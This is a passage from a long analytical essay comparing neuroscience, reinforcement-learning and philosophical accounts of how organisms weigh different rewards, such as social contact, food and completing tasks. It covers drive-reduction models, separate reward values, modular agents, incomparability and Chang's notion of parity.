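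The cloth seems to have met part of a social need with no other mouse present. If so, the regulated variable is closer to gentle touch than to company, at least in this strain. A second strain, which had a weaker need for contact, showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. People can feel less lonely after a phone call, so their social need is unlikely to depend on touch alone.

These findings do not establish a setpoint in the full sense. In the formula, a creature that goes past its setpoint is worse off, so a mouse that has had enough contact should find more of it unpleasant. Liu and colleagues showed only that the wish for contact fades, which would also happen if the reward saturated and recovered over time.

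### Whether one need changes the reward of another

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that each need lowers the reward of goods that serve other needs. A fixed weighted sum rules this out, so testing for it is a good way to distinguish the two views. Several findings on hunger support the prediction. *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* reports that mice fasted for 24 hours were much less anxious than those fasted for 12 hours or fed freely, based on their behaviour in open or raised spaces, which mice usually avoid. Switching on hunger neurons in well-fed mice also reduced their anxiety. The review *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* concludes that stimulating these neurons is enough to make animals seek food even when a competing drive is present.

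Hungry mice thus give up some safety for food, but they would also do this if hunger increased the reward of food and left the reward of safety unchanged. The anxiety tests measure caution rather than eating, but they may not rule out this explanation, because a hungry mouse that ventures into the open may be looking for food.

The evidence on whether isolation reduces eating is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that isolated mice lost weight and that signals from the isolation neurons to a part of the hypothalamus that controls appetite made mice eat less. In *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*, however, briefly isolated mice ate more, and those that ate most also showed the strongest social preference afterwards. If loneliness lowers the reward of food, these mice should have eaten less. They may have eaten to compensate for the lack of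 company, but the drive formula has no term for one good substituting for another.

People in the study by Tomova and colleagues did not crave company less after ten hours without food. They craved food less after a day alone than on the baseline day, but they had a full fridge next to them while they were alone. Ten hours may be too short for one need to suppress another.

Juechems and Summerfield cite a more direct test of how people balance two goods. Participants ran a virtual zoo and repeatedly chose between offers of lions and elephants. Their choices depended on both the size of the offers and which animal they had fewer of, as the theory predicts for two needs. However, the zoo earned money according to whichever animal was scarcer, so a player who cared only about money would also have kept the numbers even. Juechems and Summerfield also mention a 1958 experiment in which animals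 found a cue they had learned to associate with both food and water more rewarding than a cue for only one of them. An additive model predicts this too. To tell the theories apart, an experiment would have to show that the two goods together are worth more than the sum of their separate rewards.

### Goods beyond need

Animals also work for things they don't need. Hungry rats drink water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no energy, and people eat dessert when they are full. Drive reduction theory lost favour partly because of such cases.

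Keramati and Gutkin reply that an animal can't wait for digestion to find out what a meal has done for it. It estimates the effect from taste and smell, and saccharin tastes like sugar. They cite a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same water directly to the stomach, so the reward depended on the sensation of drinking. Satiety, measured by how soon the animals stopped responding, depended on the total amount of water, whichever way it arrived.

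Dessert is harder to explain, since a full person who correctly estimates its energy should avoid it. To cover very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus that does not depend on need:

reward = fall in drive + bonus for taste

With a bonus of 12, the meal that had a reward of -9 for a full person now has a reward of 3, so they eat it. In simulations, creatures with access to such food settled above their setpoint, which resembles overeating. But the bonus is a fixed term like those in the weighted sum, and a modeller can explain any amount of overeating by making the bonus large enough. Juechems and Summerfield go further and accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as buying shoes on impulse or staying at a party after one's social duties are done.

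The formula also has difficulty explaining risk-taking. In the example above, a hungry person 6 units short of energy gets a reward of 27 from a guaranteed meal, while a coin toss between a double portion and nothing has an expected reward of 18. The safe option has the higher expected reward at every level of hunger. Yet Juechems and Summerfield describe birds that take risks for food at dusk, when they need enough energy to survive a cold night. They see this as support for setpoints, since the birds aim at a target. But a smooth drive predicts that the birds will choose the safe option, unless the model also includes the danger of falling below a fatal limit.

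### Acting before the need arises

People shop for dinner after lunch and arrange to see friends before a weekend alone. A system that responded only to a present gap, as a thermostat does, would do neither. For this reason, another participant on the thread thought allostasis, or regulation in anticipation of need, was a more plausible account of what the brain does. In Keramati and Gutkin's version, an expected demand moves the setpoint in advance, so the body starts to correct a gap that hasn't yet appeared.

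They illustrate anticipation with a 1980 experiment on rats. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and each day the researchers gave a signal before injecting it. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

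Keramati and Gutkin reproduce this result without moving the setpoint. Warming up early opens a small gap at first but prevents a larger one later, so it has a higher value than waiting. Shopping after lunch also has value, because it leads to a dinner that will close a gap later. On their reading, allostasis allows only automatic responses to the expected need, whereas their theory predicts that an animal could also learn a new action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal indicates that cold is coming. Either way, anticipation is not a serious objection to the setpoint view, because a creature that chooses by value already takes future needs into account.

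### Finishing a task

Finishing a task fits this view least well of the three goods, because the body has no known measure of completed work that falls during the day as energy does. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn setpoints for goals such as financial stability, moral worth or a career. A student who sets the goal of becoming a lawyer then favours whatever brings her closer to it, such as studying for her exams instead of going out, without comparing every possible future. This would explain why people work hard to complete a puzzle or climb a mountain when the only apparent reward is having done it, and why they persist with a task that has become a net loss.

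Juechems and Summerfield cite a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers as evidence that even money can have a setpoint. The drivers tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would have paid well. But busy shifts are also more tiring, so some drivers may have stopped because they needed rest.

Learned setpoints make it unclear whether creating a new drive should count as a negative reward. Suppose someone decides to solve a crossword and thereby opens a gap with a drive of 36. If the new drive counts, starting gives a reward of −36 and finishing one step later gives 0.9 × 36 = 32.4. The total is −3.6, so nobody would ever start a crossword. If the new drive does not count, the total is 32.4, and the person should keep setting themselves easy goals, as with a constant bonus for finishing. Keramati and Gutkin assume fixed setpoints, so their formula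 does not determine which is right.

The origin of the goals is just as unclear. If people choose goals for their reward, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this problem and admit that they do not know how people arrive at their goals, though they suggest that simple needs may give rise to more complex goals and that friends and advertising supply others.

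A defender could avoid both problems by proposing one lasting need for achievement that grows when a person gets nothing done and that any worthwhile task helps to satisfy. A crossword would then serve an existing need, as a meal does, rather than create a new one. An experiment modelled on the ten-hour isolation study could test this by letting some people finish tasks all day and interrupting others just before the end of each task. If achievement is a need like food, by evening the interrupted group should crave finishing a task, and finishing almost any task should reduce the craving.

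## The view that rewards stay separate until a choice is made

The weighted-sum and drive models both combine hugs, food and finished tasks into one number before the creature learns from them. On a rival view, the creature learns about each kind of reward separately and combines them only when it has to act. For example, a person invited to spend an evening with friends would estimate separately how much food and how much affection it will bring, and combine the two estimates only when deciding whether to accept.

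### Several objectives in one body

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds to Silver and colleagues. It argues that animals are born with several objectives, such as satisfying hunger, quenching thirst, bonding with others and having sex, even though evolution favours only reproductive success. Some of these objectives divide further. For salt alone, the body has taste receptors, signals from swallowing and digestion, and detectors that respond to the concentration of the blood. People also have moral aims and values such as security, pleasure and autonomy.

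The questioner on LessWrong guessed that touch works through oxytocin and finished tasks through dopamine. Vamplew and colleagues doubt that any one chemical could be a universal reward signal, but they don't assign each type of reward its own chemical either. Dopamine release follows unexpected success in many areas of life and seems to signal how far an outcome exceeded expectations, so a fully expected dinner brings no release.

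Silver and colleagues could accept all of this, because they say that a scalar reward can combine several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues argue that even a single brain signal that combined everything would count as multi-objective, because it would have evolved to serve several ends. This makes their biological claim very hard to refute. It also removes much of the disagreement, because Silver and colleagues have just such a signal in mind. To show that scalar reward is not enough, Vamplew and colleagues need a reason why the rewards can't be merged. Apart from a formal argument that no scalar can represent certain preferences, they offer two reasons, one about time and one about context.

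### Pain, hunger and time

Pain requires an immediate response, while the response to hunger can wait for hours or even days. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that a single reward signal could not combine pain and hunger.

However, a sum can contain terms that change at different speeds. Suppose a woman's pain and hunger are both subtracted from her reward each minute. Holding a hot pan takes away 50 points a minute. Hunger takes away nothing straight after a meal, but the loss per minute grows by 0.01 points every minute. She drops the pan at once, because holding it for even one more minute would lose her 50 points. Five hours after lunch, she is losing 3 points a minute to hunger, so delaying dinner for a ten-minute phone call loses her only about 30 points and may be worth it. If she still hasn't eaten after 20 hours, she is losing 12 points a minute, and waiting another hour would lose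 her more than 700. A single combined reward for each minute is enough to make her respond quickly to pain and slowly to hunger.

A better argument from time would be that people discount different rewards at different rates. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Bases* that people discount money much more slowly than food or water. Suppose a day's delay halves the value of lunch but reduces the value of a payment by a tenth. If lunch is worth 10 now and the payment 8, the person chooses lunch when both are immediate. When both are a day away, lunch is worth 5 and the payment 7.2, so the person chooses the payment. Separate values with separate discount factors can produce this reversal, but a single stream of reward with one discount factor can't, because the delay would multiply both values by the same number.

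Money is awkward evidence for this, though, because people can spend it whenever they like, whereas lunch is useful mainly to someone who is hungry when it arrives. Money may keep its value better over a delay for that reason, rather than because people discount each kind of reward differently.

The argument from context concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead that seems to represent the value of possible rewards. Its signal for food is higher when a person is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues accept that something like a common currency might exist there, but they say its exchange rate with the body's various needs changes with context, which limits any account with a single objective. In a shorter version of the paper, also called *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023), they say that a scalar reward encodes "a single, fixed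 weighting of objectives".

The thermostat model still produces a single number even though its weights change, so changing trade-offs between rewards are an objection to fixed weights, not to scalars in general. They do cause trouble for a creature that remembers only totals, because those totals reflect its needs at the time it learned them.

### A common scale without a common currency

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls argues that the brain can compare rewards but does not merge them. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (Rolls, 2021), different rewards share a common scale but not a common currency, because an animal must know which reward it is working for. A thirsty monkey that received only an unlabelled signal of 5 would know that something good was available, but not whether to climb a tree for fruit or go down to the river. The scale must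 be common because a monkey whose food signal was always far stronger than every other signal would do nothing but eat.

Rolls's best-known evidence concerns satiety. He recorded from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus that responded to the sight of food and to a sweet taste. After the monkey had had its fill of the sweet taste, the neuron stopped responding to it but responded strongly when Rolls took out a peanut. When he fed the monkey banana until it wanted no more, the neuron stopped responding to banana but still responded to peanuts. The monkey went on eating whatever the neuron still responded to.

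Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes where activity often tracks the value of options, stop responding to a food once a monkey has eaten its fill of it, but still respond to other foods. Each neuron there also has its own pattern of responses to taste, texture and temperature, so together the neurons preserve information about what the food is. Satiety has little effect on responses in brain areas that process taste earlier.

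Rolls thinks that this kind of satiety probably exists for every type of reward, but not for punishments. His 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that it has an evolutionary advantage because it makes animals switch between rewards, so they take in a wide range of nutrients and explore a wide range of rewards. This would explain why someone who has had enough hugs starts to want dinner. But the recordings concern food. They show that the brain tracks satiety separately for different foods, which a scalar model also requires, and the saturation curves in the weighted sum produced the same switching with a single number.

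An animal could learn that the path to the river has a value of 5 and follow it without any record that the path leads to water, so the argument that an animal must know what it is working for is also incomplete. AlphaZero plays Go very well with an unlabelled reward. The label becomes useful when needs change. Once the monkey has drunk its fill, the path to the river should lose value and the path to the fruit tree should not, but the monkey can't tell which is which if it remembers only the totals.

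### One learned value for each kind of reward

Millidge and colleagues turn this idea into a model of learning. They illustrate it with an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sugar water and another signalled extremely salty water, which the experimenters delivered straight into the rats' mouths. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, although they had always found salty water unpleasant.

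In the model, the rat records how much of each kind of reward it receives. For each kind, it also learns a separate value, which is its estimate of how much of that reward will follow each cue, now and later. Whenever something happens, it corrects each estimate:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward of this kind + γ × value of what comes next - old value)

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far one experience moves the estimate. Only at the moment of choice does the rat combine the values, using its current needs as weights:

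total value = w₁ × value₁ + w₂ × value₂ + ...

Suppose the sweet lever signals 1 unit of sugar and the salty lever signals 1 unit of salt, with no discounting. The weight on sugar is always 1. The weight on salt is -1 when the rat has enough salt and 2 when it has too little.

| | Sweet lever | Salty lever |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar expected | 1 | 0 |
| Salt expected | 0 | 1 |
| Total value with enough salt | 1 | -1 |
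| Total value when short of salt | 1 | 2 |

The injection changes one weight. The rat has nothing to relearn, because the lever still signals the same amount of salt, and the new total is already higher for the salty lever.

A rat that stored only the totals, 1 for the sweet lever and -1 for the salty one, would still avoid the salty lever after the injection. If it did taste the salty water, the reward would now be 2, and with a learning rate of 0.2 its estimate would rise from -1 to -0.4. Four more tastes would bring the estimate to 0.08, 0.46, 0.77 and 1.02, so the rat would need five tastes before it preferred the salty lever. If it could get the water only by approaching the lever, it might never find out that salt had become rewarding.

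Millidge and colleagues suggest that the weights could depend on the distance from a setpoint, which would make the weight on salt negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little. The model therefore combines easily with the thermostat view. It also assumes that rats have evolved a built-in record for salt, because an animal can instantly revalue only goods that it records separately. Millidge and colleagues think that social rewards may have such a record and that the brain may learn others, but they don't test either suggestion. It is therefore unclear whether finishing a task would have its own value or count only through praise, rest and money.

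The simplest version of the model learns about every kind of reward regardless of need. This conflicts with one experiment, in which fish that had first met a stimulus when hungry later chose it much more often than an equally tasty alternative they had met when full. A revised version multiplies the learning rate by the square of the current weight. A rat that dislikes salt, with a weight of -1, still learns about it at full speed, but a rat with a weight of 0 would learn nothing about salt, so it should not be able to revalue the lever at once. Testing rats that were indifferent to salt during training would be a good check on this version.

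The salt experiment rules out models in which the rat stores only total reward and learns only from experience, but other models can explain the result. The rat might remember that the lever leads to salty water and work out that salty water would now be good. Millidge and colleagues don't deny that mammals plan this way, but they favour a simpler mechanism, partly because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs.

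Another alternative, the successor representation, stores how often each situation leads to every other situation and applies the current rewards to this record. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, it performed about as well as separate values, but it stored 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while separate values needed only 36 × 3 = 108. However, it can adapt to any new reward, while separate values work only if the new reward is a weighted sum of the kinds of reward the animal already tracks.

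### Where the adding happens

The total value in this model is a weighted sum, as in the LessWrong formula. Millidge and colleagues prove that if the weights never change, their model arrives at the same values as an ordinary learner that adds the rewards first and learns only from the total. In that case, an observer could not tell from the animal's choices which way it learns.

The dispute is therefore partly about where the rewards are added together. A shopper who keeps itemised receipts can work out what last month's shopping would cost if the price of butter doubled, but one who wrote down only the totals would have to go back to the shop. Both paid a single sum each time and can compare one basket with another.

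The model has some of the same limits as addition. To capture Anna's preference for a better meal when she has company, it would need another record for meals with friends, with its own weight. Millidge and colleagues also acknowledge that drive models can explain why one need reduces the reward of goods that serve another. In their own formula, thirst could reduce the reward of food only by changing the weight on food.

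### One learner or four

Keeping rewards separate might also help a creature learn. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), using a simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent had four internal levels, such as energy and water, which started at 0.5 and had a setpoint of 5. With each step, each level rose by the amount of its matching resource at the agent's new location, and all four levels fell slowly over time. The agent could see only the squares around it. It had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

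One version was a single neural network. Its reward was the fall in an overall drive, calculated with Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The other version had four smaller networks, with about the same number of adjustable parameters in total. Each received a reward for only one of the four levels. At every step, each of the four networks estimated the value of moving in each direction. The agent added the four estimates for each direction and usually chose the direction with the highest total.

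The single network needed a long period of random movement at the start to learn well. With almost no random movement, the four networks did as well as or better than the best single networks, and they reached their setpoints sooner. Halfway through the run, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The single network then had trouble keeping the other three levels steady and did not clearly recover, while the four networks were hardly affected.

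Dulberg and colleagues suggest that separate needs make an agent explore without being instructed to. When the agent is short of water, the water network's estimates dominate and lead it to places where the food network's estimates would not have led it. The food network still learns about those places. Each network may also have less to learn, because it can leave out whatever doesn't affect its own level.

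The group followed this up in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), which compared the two designs in a wider range of environments. Agents made up of single-need learners again explored without outside prompting and coped better with changing environments. They also kept their levels steady as the number of needs increased. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the learners as competing when the agent selects an action. In the 2022 version, however, the agent added their estimates, so a direction that was fairly good for all four needs could beat one that was excellent for one.

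The 2022 test with the fixed level may exaggerate the benefit of separation, because the two designs differed in their reward formulas as well as in the number of learners. In the settings Dulberg and colleagues used, the single network's drive was the square root of the sum of the gaps between levels and setpoints, each raised to the fourth power. Fixing one level at 20 creates a permanent gap of 15. If another level is 1 unit below its setpoint, closing that gap lowers the drive only from 225.002 to 225, a reward of about 0.002. Without the fixed level, closing the same gap would give a reward of 1, which the separate network for that level still receives. The single network may have failed to correct the other levels because its reward for doing so had almost disappeared. A fairer test would give a single network the sum of the four separate rewards.

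Adding the estimates of separate learners can also lead to bad choices, because each network's estimate assumes that every later move will serve that network's own reward. For example, a crossroads might have 10 units of food down one road and 10 units of water down the other, while a nearby garden has 6 units of each. The food and water networks each value the crossroads at 10, for a total of 20, while the garden's total is 12. The agent goes to the crossroads but can take only one road, so it gets 10. A single learner trained on the total reward would choose the garden. This problem may have mattered little in the grid, because a discount factor of 0.5 gave little weight to rewards more than a few steps away. The values in *Reward Bases* avoid the problem because they reflect what the animal's actual behaviour led to, though they can become outdated when new needs change that behaviour.

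### Giving a single learner more information

A defender of the single learner can reply that the learner only needs its internal state as an input. It could then learn that the river has a high value when it is thirsty and a low value when it isn't, without having to relearn this every time it drank.

But Dulberg and colleagues had already given their single network all four internal levels, and it still learned more slowly. In their initial tests, it did reliably bring its levels close to the setpoints by the end of training, and it performed better when it had more time to explore at the start.

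One reason Millidge and colleagues give for this is that a single learner has to discover from experience how each need affects each value, whereas their model has the multiplication built in. Another is that the single learner has far more situations to learn about. With ten possible levels of each need, the room with 36 squares and three kinds of object would give 36 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 36,000 combinations of position and need, compared with 108 separate values. A neural network can generalise between similar combinations, so it would not have to learn all 36,000 separately. But it has little to generalise from when a need is entirely new, as the lack of salt was for the rats.

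For hugs and food, this advantage may be small. Most adults have been hungry, full, lonely and tired of company many times, so a single learner would have had many chances to learn what to seek in each state. The two designs should differ more when a need is new or unusually strong. For example, a student living alone for the first time might look forward to family dinners that used to bore her. Separate values would explain this, but she might also simply imagine the dinner and notice that it now appeals to her.

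### Different types of reward in AI

The closest equivalent in AI to different types of reward is the vector reward in multi-objective reinforcement learning. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to limit travel time, energy use and expected harm. A developer can keep a separate score for each and have the system learn a range of driving styles, each best for a different balance of the three. If people later decide that safety should count for more, the system can switch to a style it has already learned, much as the rat could turn to salt without relearning.

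Many AI systems instead receive a total reward that the developer has already added up. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes work by Yoshida and colleagues in which the agent senses its internal state, but its reward is the sum of a term for keeping that state steady and a penalty related to its own body. The choice of terms matters, since an agent with a simple reward for capturing food did not learn to keep its internal state steady.

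Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate rewards are usually easier to specify than one formula that covers everything, and that they let a system explain which trade-off it made. Someone still has to decide how the system should choose between, for example, a faster journey and a safer one. They could set weights or use another rule, such as a maximum level of risk.

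## The view that there is no general scale of value

The models so far disagree about when hugs, food and finished tasks are combined into one number, but in all of them the person has that number by the time they act. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, think that people often choose without one. They think people can compare options only with respect to a covering value, a standard that depends on their goal or state at the time, and that no higher scale, such as utility or happiness, measures one covering value against another.

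### Covering values

Walasek and Brown imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has an h-index of 62, meaning that 62 of her papers have at least 62 citations each, and students rate her teaching at 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. If the university cares about both research and teaching, it can't work out whether A's 22-point lead in h-index outweighs B's 3-point lead in teaching, because there is no further scale of "academic quality" on which both count.

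People can still make trade-offs within one covering value. Suppose one step more extraversion improves someone's teaching by 0.7, and one step more conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. For teaching, one step of extraversion then makes up for losing 1.75 steps of conscientiousness. For research, conscientiousness may matter more. Each covering value therefore has its own weights, whereas the LessWrong formula uses a single set for everything.

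The same idea applies to someone choosing whether to spend a free evening seeing a friend, cooking a meal or finishing some work. If she is lonely, company is the covering value and she sees her friend. If she is hungry, she cooks, and she can trade taste against freshness when she decides what to make. But she can't calculate how much better the meal would have to be to make up for an hour less with her friend.

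The thermostat model also predicts that she will choose differently when she is lonely than when she is hungry. The two views differ when she is both. In the thermostat model, loneliness and hunger add to the same drive, so one of the two evenings reduces it more. According to Walasek and Brown, she has two covering values and no common scale for comparing them.

They admit that it is hard to prove that something does not exist, but argue that several puzzling findings would be less surprising if people had no general scale of value. For example, how much people pay for pain relief depends strongly on how much money they have. In experiments where people chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre, those who could answer "cannot compare" did so almost 20 per cent of the time.

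Neither finding is strong evidence for this view. If the reward from money saturates, a weighted sum also predicts that people with more money will pay more for relief. People may also say they can't compare two apartments when they only find the comparison difficult.

It is also unclear where one covering value ends and another begins. Walasek and Brown assume that a selector can't weigh teaching against research to judge who would be the better colleague, but it isn't obvious why she can't if she can weigh extraversion against conscientiousness to judge who would teach better.

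### Ranking the options in each respect

Someone with several covering values can choose between options without deciding how much food is worth an hour of company. She can consider only one value, such as company. She can go through the values in order and choose by the first one on which the options differ. She can also compare two options in each respect and take the one that is better in more respects.

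Walasek and Brown do not say what determines the order in which the covering values are considered. A general scale could set the order by showing which covering value matters most, but they reject such a scale. They accept that the order must come from something else.

All three methods can work with ranks alone. If three units of better food can't be compared with six units of better company, recording the units doesn't help. A person only needs to know which evening is best, second best and worst in each respect.

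Combining such rankings is the problem the economist Kenneth Arrow studied in 1950, with voters in place of covering values. He showed that when there are three or more options, no rule can always produce a complete and consistent overall ranking while meeting these conditions:

- The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
- An option that is ahead of another in every respect is also ahead of it overall.
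- The overall order of two options depends only on how each respect ranks those two.
- No single respect always decides.

Majority rule shows how the trouble arises. Suppose the friend lives nearby but has only crisps to offer, so the visit leaves an hour for work. Cooking takes all evening, though a flatmate will be in the kitchen. Working means staying alone with a decent sandwich. The ranks are:

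| | Friend | Meal | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Food | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Progress with work | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The person prefers the friend to the meal because the friend is better on company and progress. They prefer the meal to work because the meal is better on company and food, and they prefer work to the friend because work is better on food and progress. No scalar reward can reproduce this cycle, because the friend's number would have to be higher than itself.

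If she compares two evenings and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the result depends on where she starts. She chooses work if she compares the friend and the meal first, but the friend if she compares the meal and work first.

Adding the ranks avoids cycles, but losing an option that a person had not chosen can then reverse her preference between the others. Walasek and Brown describe someone who ranks three apartments on seven criteria. The totals are 13, 14 and 15, and a lower total is better, so she prefers the first apartment. If the second is no longer available and she ranks the other two again, the first has a total of 11 and the third has 10, so she now prefers the third. The invitation to a family reunion changed Anna's evening in a similar way.

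Walasek and Brown call such inconsistencies inevitable, which is too strong. They describe Arrow's last condition as giving every vote the same weight, but it only forbids one respect from always overriding the others. Someone who always decided by food, and used company and progress only to break ties, would never contradict herself. Cycles also require particular rankings, such as those in the table, where each evening comes last in one respect. With three options and three respects, majority rule can't produce a cycle if at least one option is never ranked last.

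Walasek and Brown are also unclear about how often the problem arises. They say that several covering values are often relevant to a choice, but also that in everyday life there is usually no doubt about which one matters. If the second claim is right, most people will seldom face a cycle.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), question whether the brain normally computes what things are worth. They borrow the economist Milton Friedman's example of a good billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew a lot of geometry. The example makes the same point as Spurrett's sea slug.

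Hayden and Niv's main alternative is direct policy learning. A policy is a set of tendencies to act in certain ways, and a creature can improve it without estimating the value of each action. In their example, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Suppose each action is pressing a different lever, and a monkey at first presses the levers at random. The model has a critic, which learns how much juice to expect on average (2.25 drops), and an actor, which holds a tendency to press each lever.

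When lever 1 gives 1 drop, that is 1.25 drops below average, so the monkey becomes less likely to press it. When lever 3 gives 3 drops, that is 0.75 above average, so the monkey becomes more likely to press it. As the monkey presses the better levers more often, its average approaches 3 drops, and lever 2's reward is then clearly below average. Levers 3 and 4 are equally good, but by chance the monkey will come to press one of them more often, and it may end up pressing only that one.

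| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 | Lever 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops of juice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Tendency after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The monkey now gets as much juice as possible, just as it would if it had compared four values. But its tendencies don't show what the levers are worth. Its tendency to choose lever 4 is the same as its tendency to choose lever 1, although lever 4 gives three times as much juice.

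This example is simpler than that of hugs and food because it has only one kind of reward. A creature that receives both hugs and juice needs a common measure to tell whether a hug is better or worse than its average result. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes a common reward in this sense, though they add that this reward need not be as consistent as economists require. Direct policy learning therefore still needs a common measure for learning, even though it doesn't use one to choose. In *Reward Bases*, by contrast, the rat learns the values of sugar and salt separately and adds them when it chooses.

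Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues as evidence for policy learning. Participants learned which of two options gave rewards more often and which of two others gave punishments less often. They then chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the one that sometimes punished them, although the other never did. A learned policy explains this, because they had got used to choosing the punishing option and avoiding the rewarding one. Hayden and Niv say that learning the options' values can't explain it. But the weighted sum that Molinaro and Collins proposed can, because it adds a reward for having picked the better option in a pair.

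Honeybees show how a group can choose well without any member making a full comparison. A swarm looking for a new home sends out scouts. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways, including size, sunlight and safety from predators, but each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately. If the site seems good enough, the scout returns and signals its quality to other bees. Scouts from different sites compete for supporters until one site wins. The swarm never fully calculates each site's worth, but it still needs a common measure, because each scout has to turn the few things it checked into one signal of quality.

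### Small improvements and parity

Walasek and Brown took the idea of covering values from the philosopher Ruth Chang, but she draws a different conclusion from it. In *Hard Choices*, Chang distinguishes incommensurable things, which have no common unit of measurement, from incomparable things, which nobody can rank. No unit measures both an apple pie and a lifetime achievement, yet the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being. Chang also allows broad standards of comparison, such as "goodness as a career", which covers both financial security and intellectual excitement. On her view, the university could compare its two candidates overall.

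She nevertheless thinks that some comparisons don't fit on a scale. Suppose someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier than the other. They then add whipped cream to the pie, which makes it tastier, but they still find neither dessert tastier than the other.

If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet. For instance, if the sorbet and the plain pie both scored 5, the pie with cream would score more than 5. But the pie with cream isn't tastier than the sorbet, so the sorbet and the plain pie are not equally tasty, even though neither is tastier than the other. No pair of numbers can represent this, since one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

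Chang concludes that the two desserts are on a par, a fourth relation that she defended in *The possibility of parity* (2002). They differ in value, but neither is better. They are still comparable, because a thimbleful of sorbet would be worse than a generous slice of pie. An evening with a friend and an evening spent finishing work might also be on a par. A slightly better dinner with the friend would not settle the choice, though an excellent one might.

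A defender of the single number can reply that people compare similar things more accurately than different ones. Suppose the sorbet and the pie both score 5 and the pie with cream scores 5.5. If someone can notice a difference of 0.1 between two slices of pie, but no difference smaller than 1 between pie and sorbet, she will make all three of Chang's judgements. Chang suggests adding more cream if the improvement is too small to notice, but this only ensures that the improved pie is noticeably better than the plain one.

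Chang's stronger answer is that people have authority over what tastes better to them at the moment, so there is no hidden score for them to get wrong. Repeated choices could test this. If there is a hidden score, the cream should make the person choose pie over sorbet more often, even if they insist each time that neither is tastier. Parity alone does not predict such a shift. But Chang's argument is about what people can rationally judge, so how often they choose each dessert might not show whether she is right.

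In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, so it depends on ruling out the alternatives. One alternative is that "better" is vague in hard cases, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, she replies that people can settle whether to call the man bald by deciding where to draw the line. But someone who simply decides to call banking a better career than interior design has not settled which is better.

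The items could also be incomparable. Chang argues that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If a thimbleful of sorbet is comparable with the pie, then so is a slightly larger portion, and so on up to a full bowl. *Parity and Comparability* objects that this principle assumes what Chang has to prove. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of the word "comparable". The argument does resemble the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand at a time never stops a heap from being a heap, even when no sand is left.

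Parity also allows a series of permissible choices to leave a person worse off. In Chang's example, a person turns down a banking job for one in interior design, and then leaves design for a banking job identical to the first but without the bonus. Design is on a par with both banking jobs, so each choice is permissible, but she ends up with a worse job than the one she turned down. Economists would see this as similar to a money pump. Chang thinks such losses are a normal part of a rational life, because people need to be free to change direction.

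### Choices that any number could fit

People do choose between friends, meals and work every day, and often predictably. The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses the example of a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, which suggests to him that she can weigh the two dangers. Walasek and Brown reply that a simple rule, such as ignoring any risk below one in 1,000, could produce the same choice. A test to distinguish these explanations would have to vary both dangers. Someone who weighs them would accept a higher risk of miscarriage to cure a worse infection, while someone with a fixed threshold would not.

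The fact that people choose is weak evidence for a general scale, since a modeller can find a reward to fit any behaviour. To support the scalar view, the values assigned to the options must stay fixed long enough to predict new choices. For example, someone who chooses the friend over the meal and the meal over work should also choose the friend over work.

If she chooses work instead, a defender can say that her situation has changed, so a meal when she is hungry counts as a different option from a meal when she is full. This is reasonable when the modeller can measure the change separately, for instance by how long ago she last ate, and says in advance how it will affect her choice.

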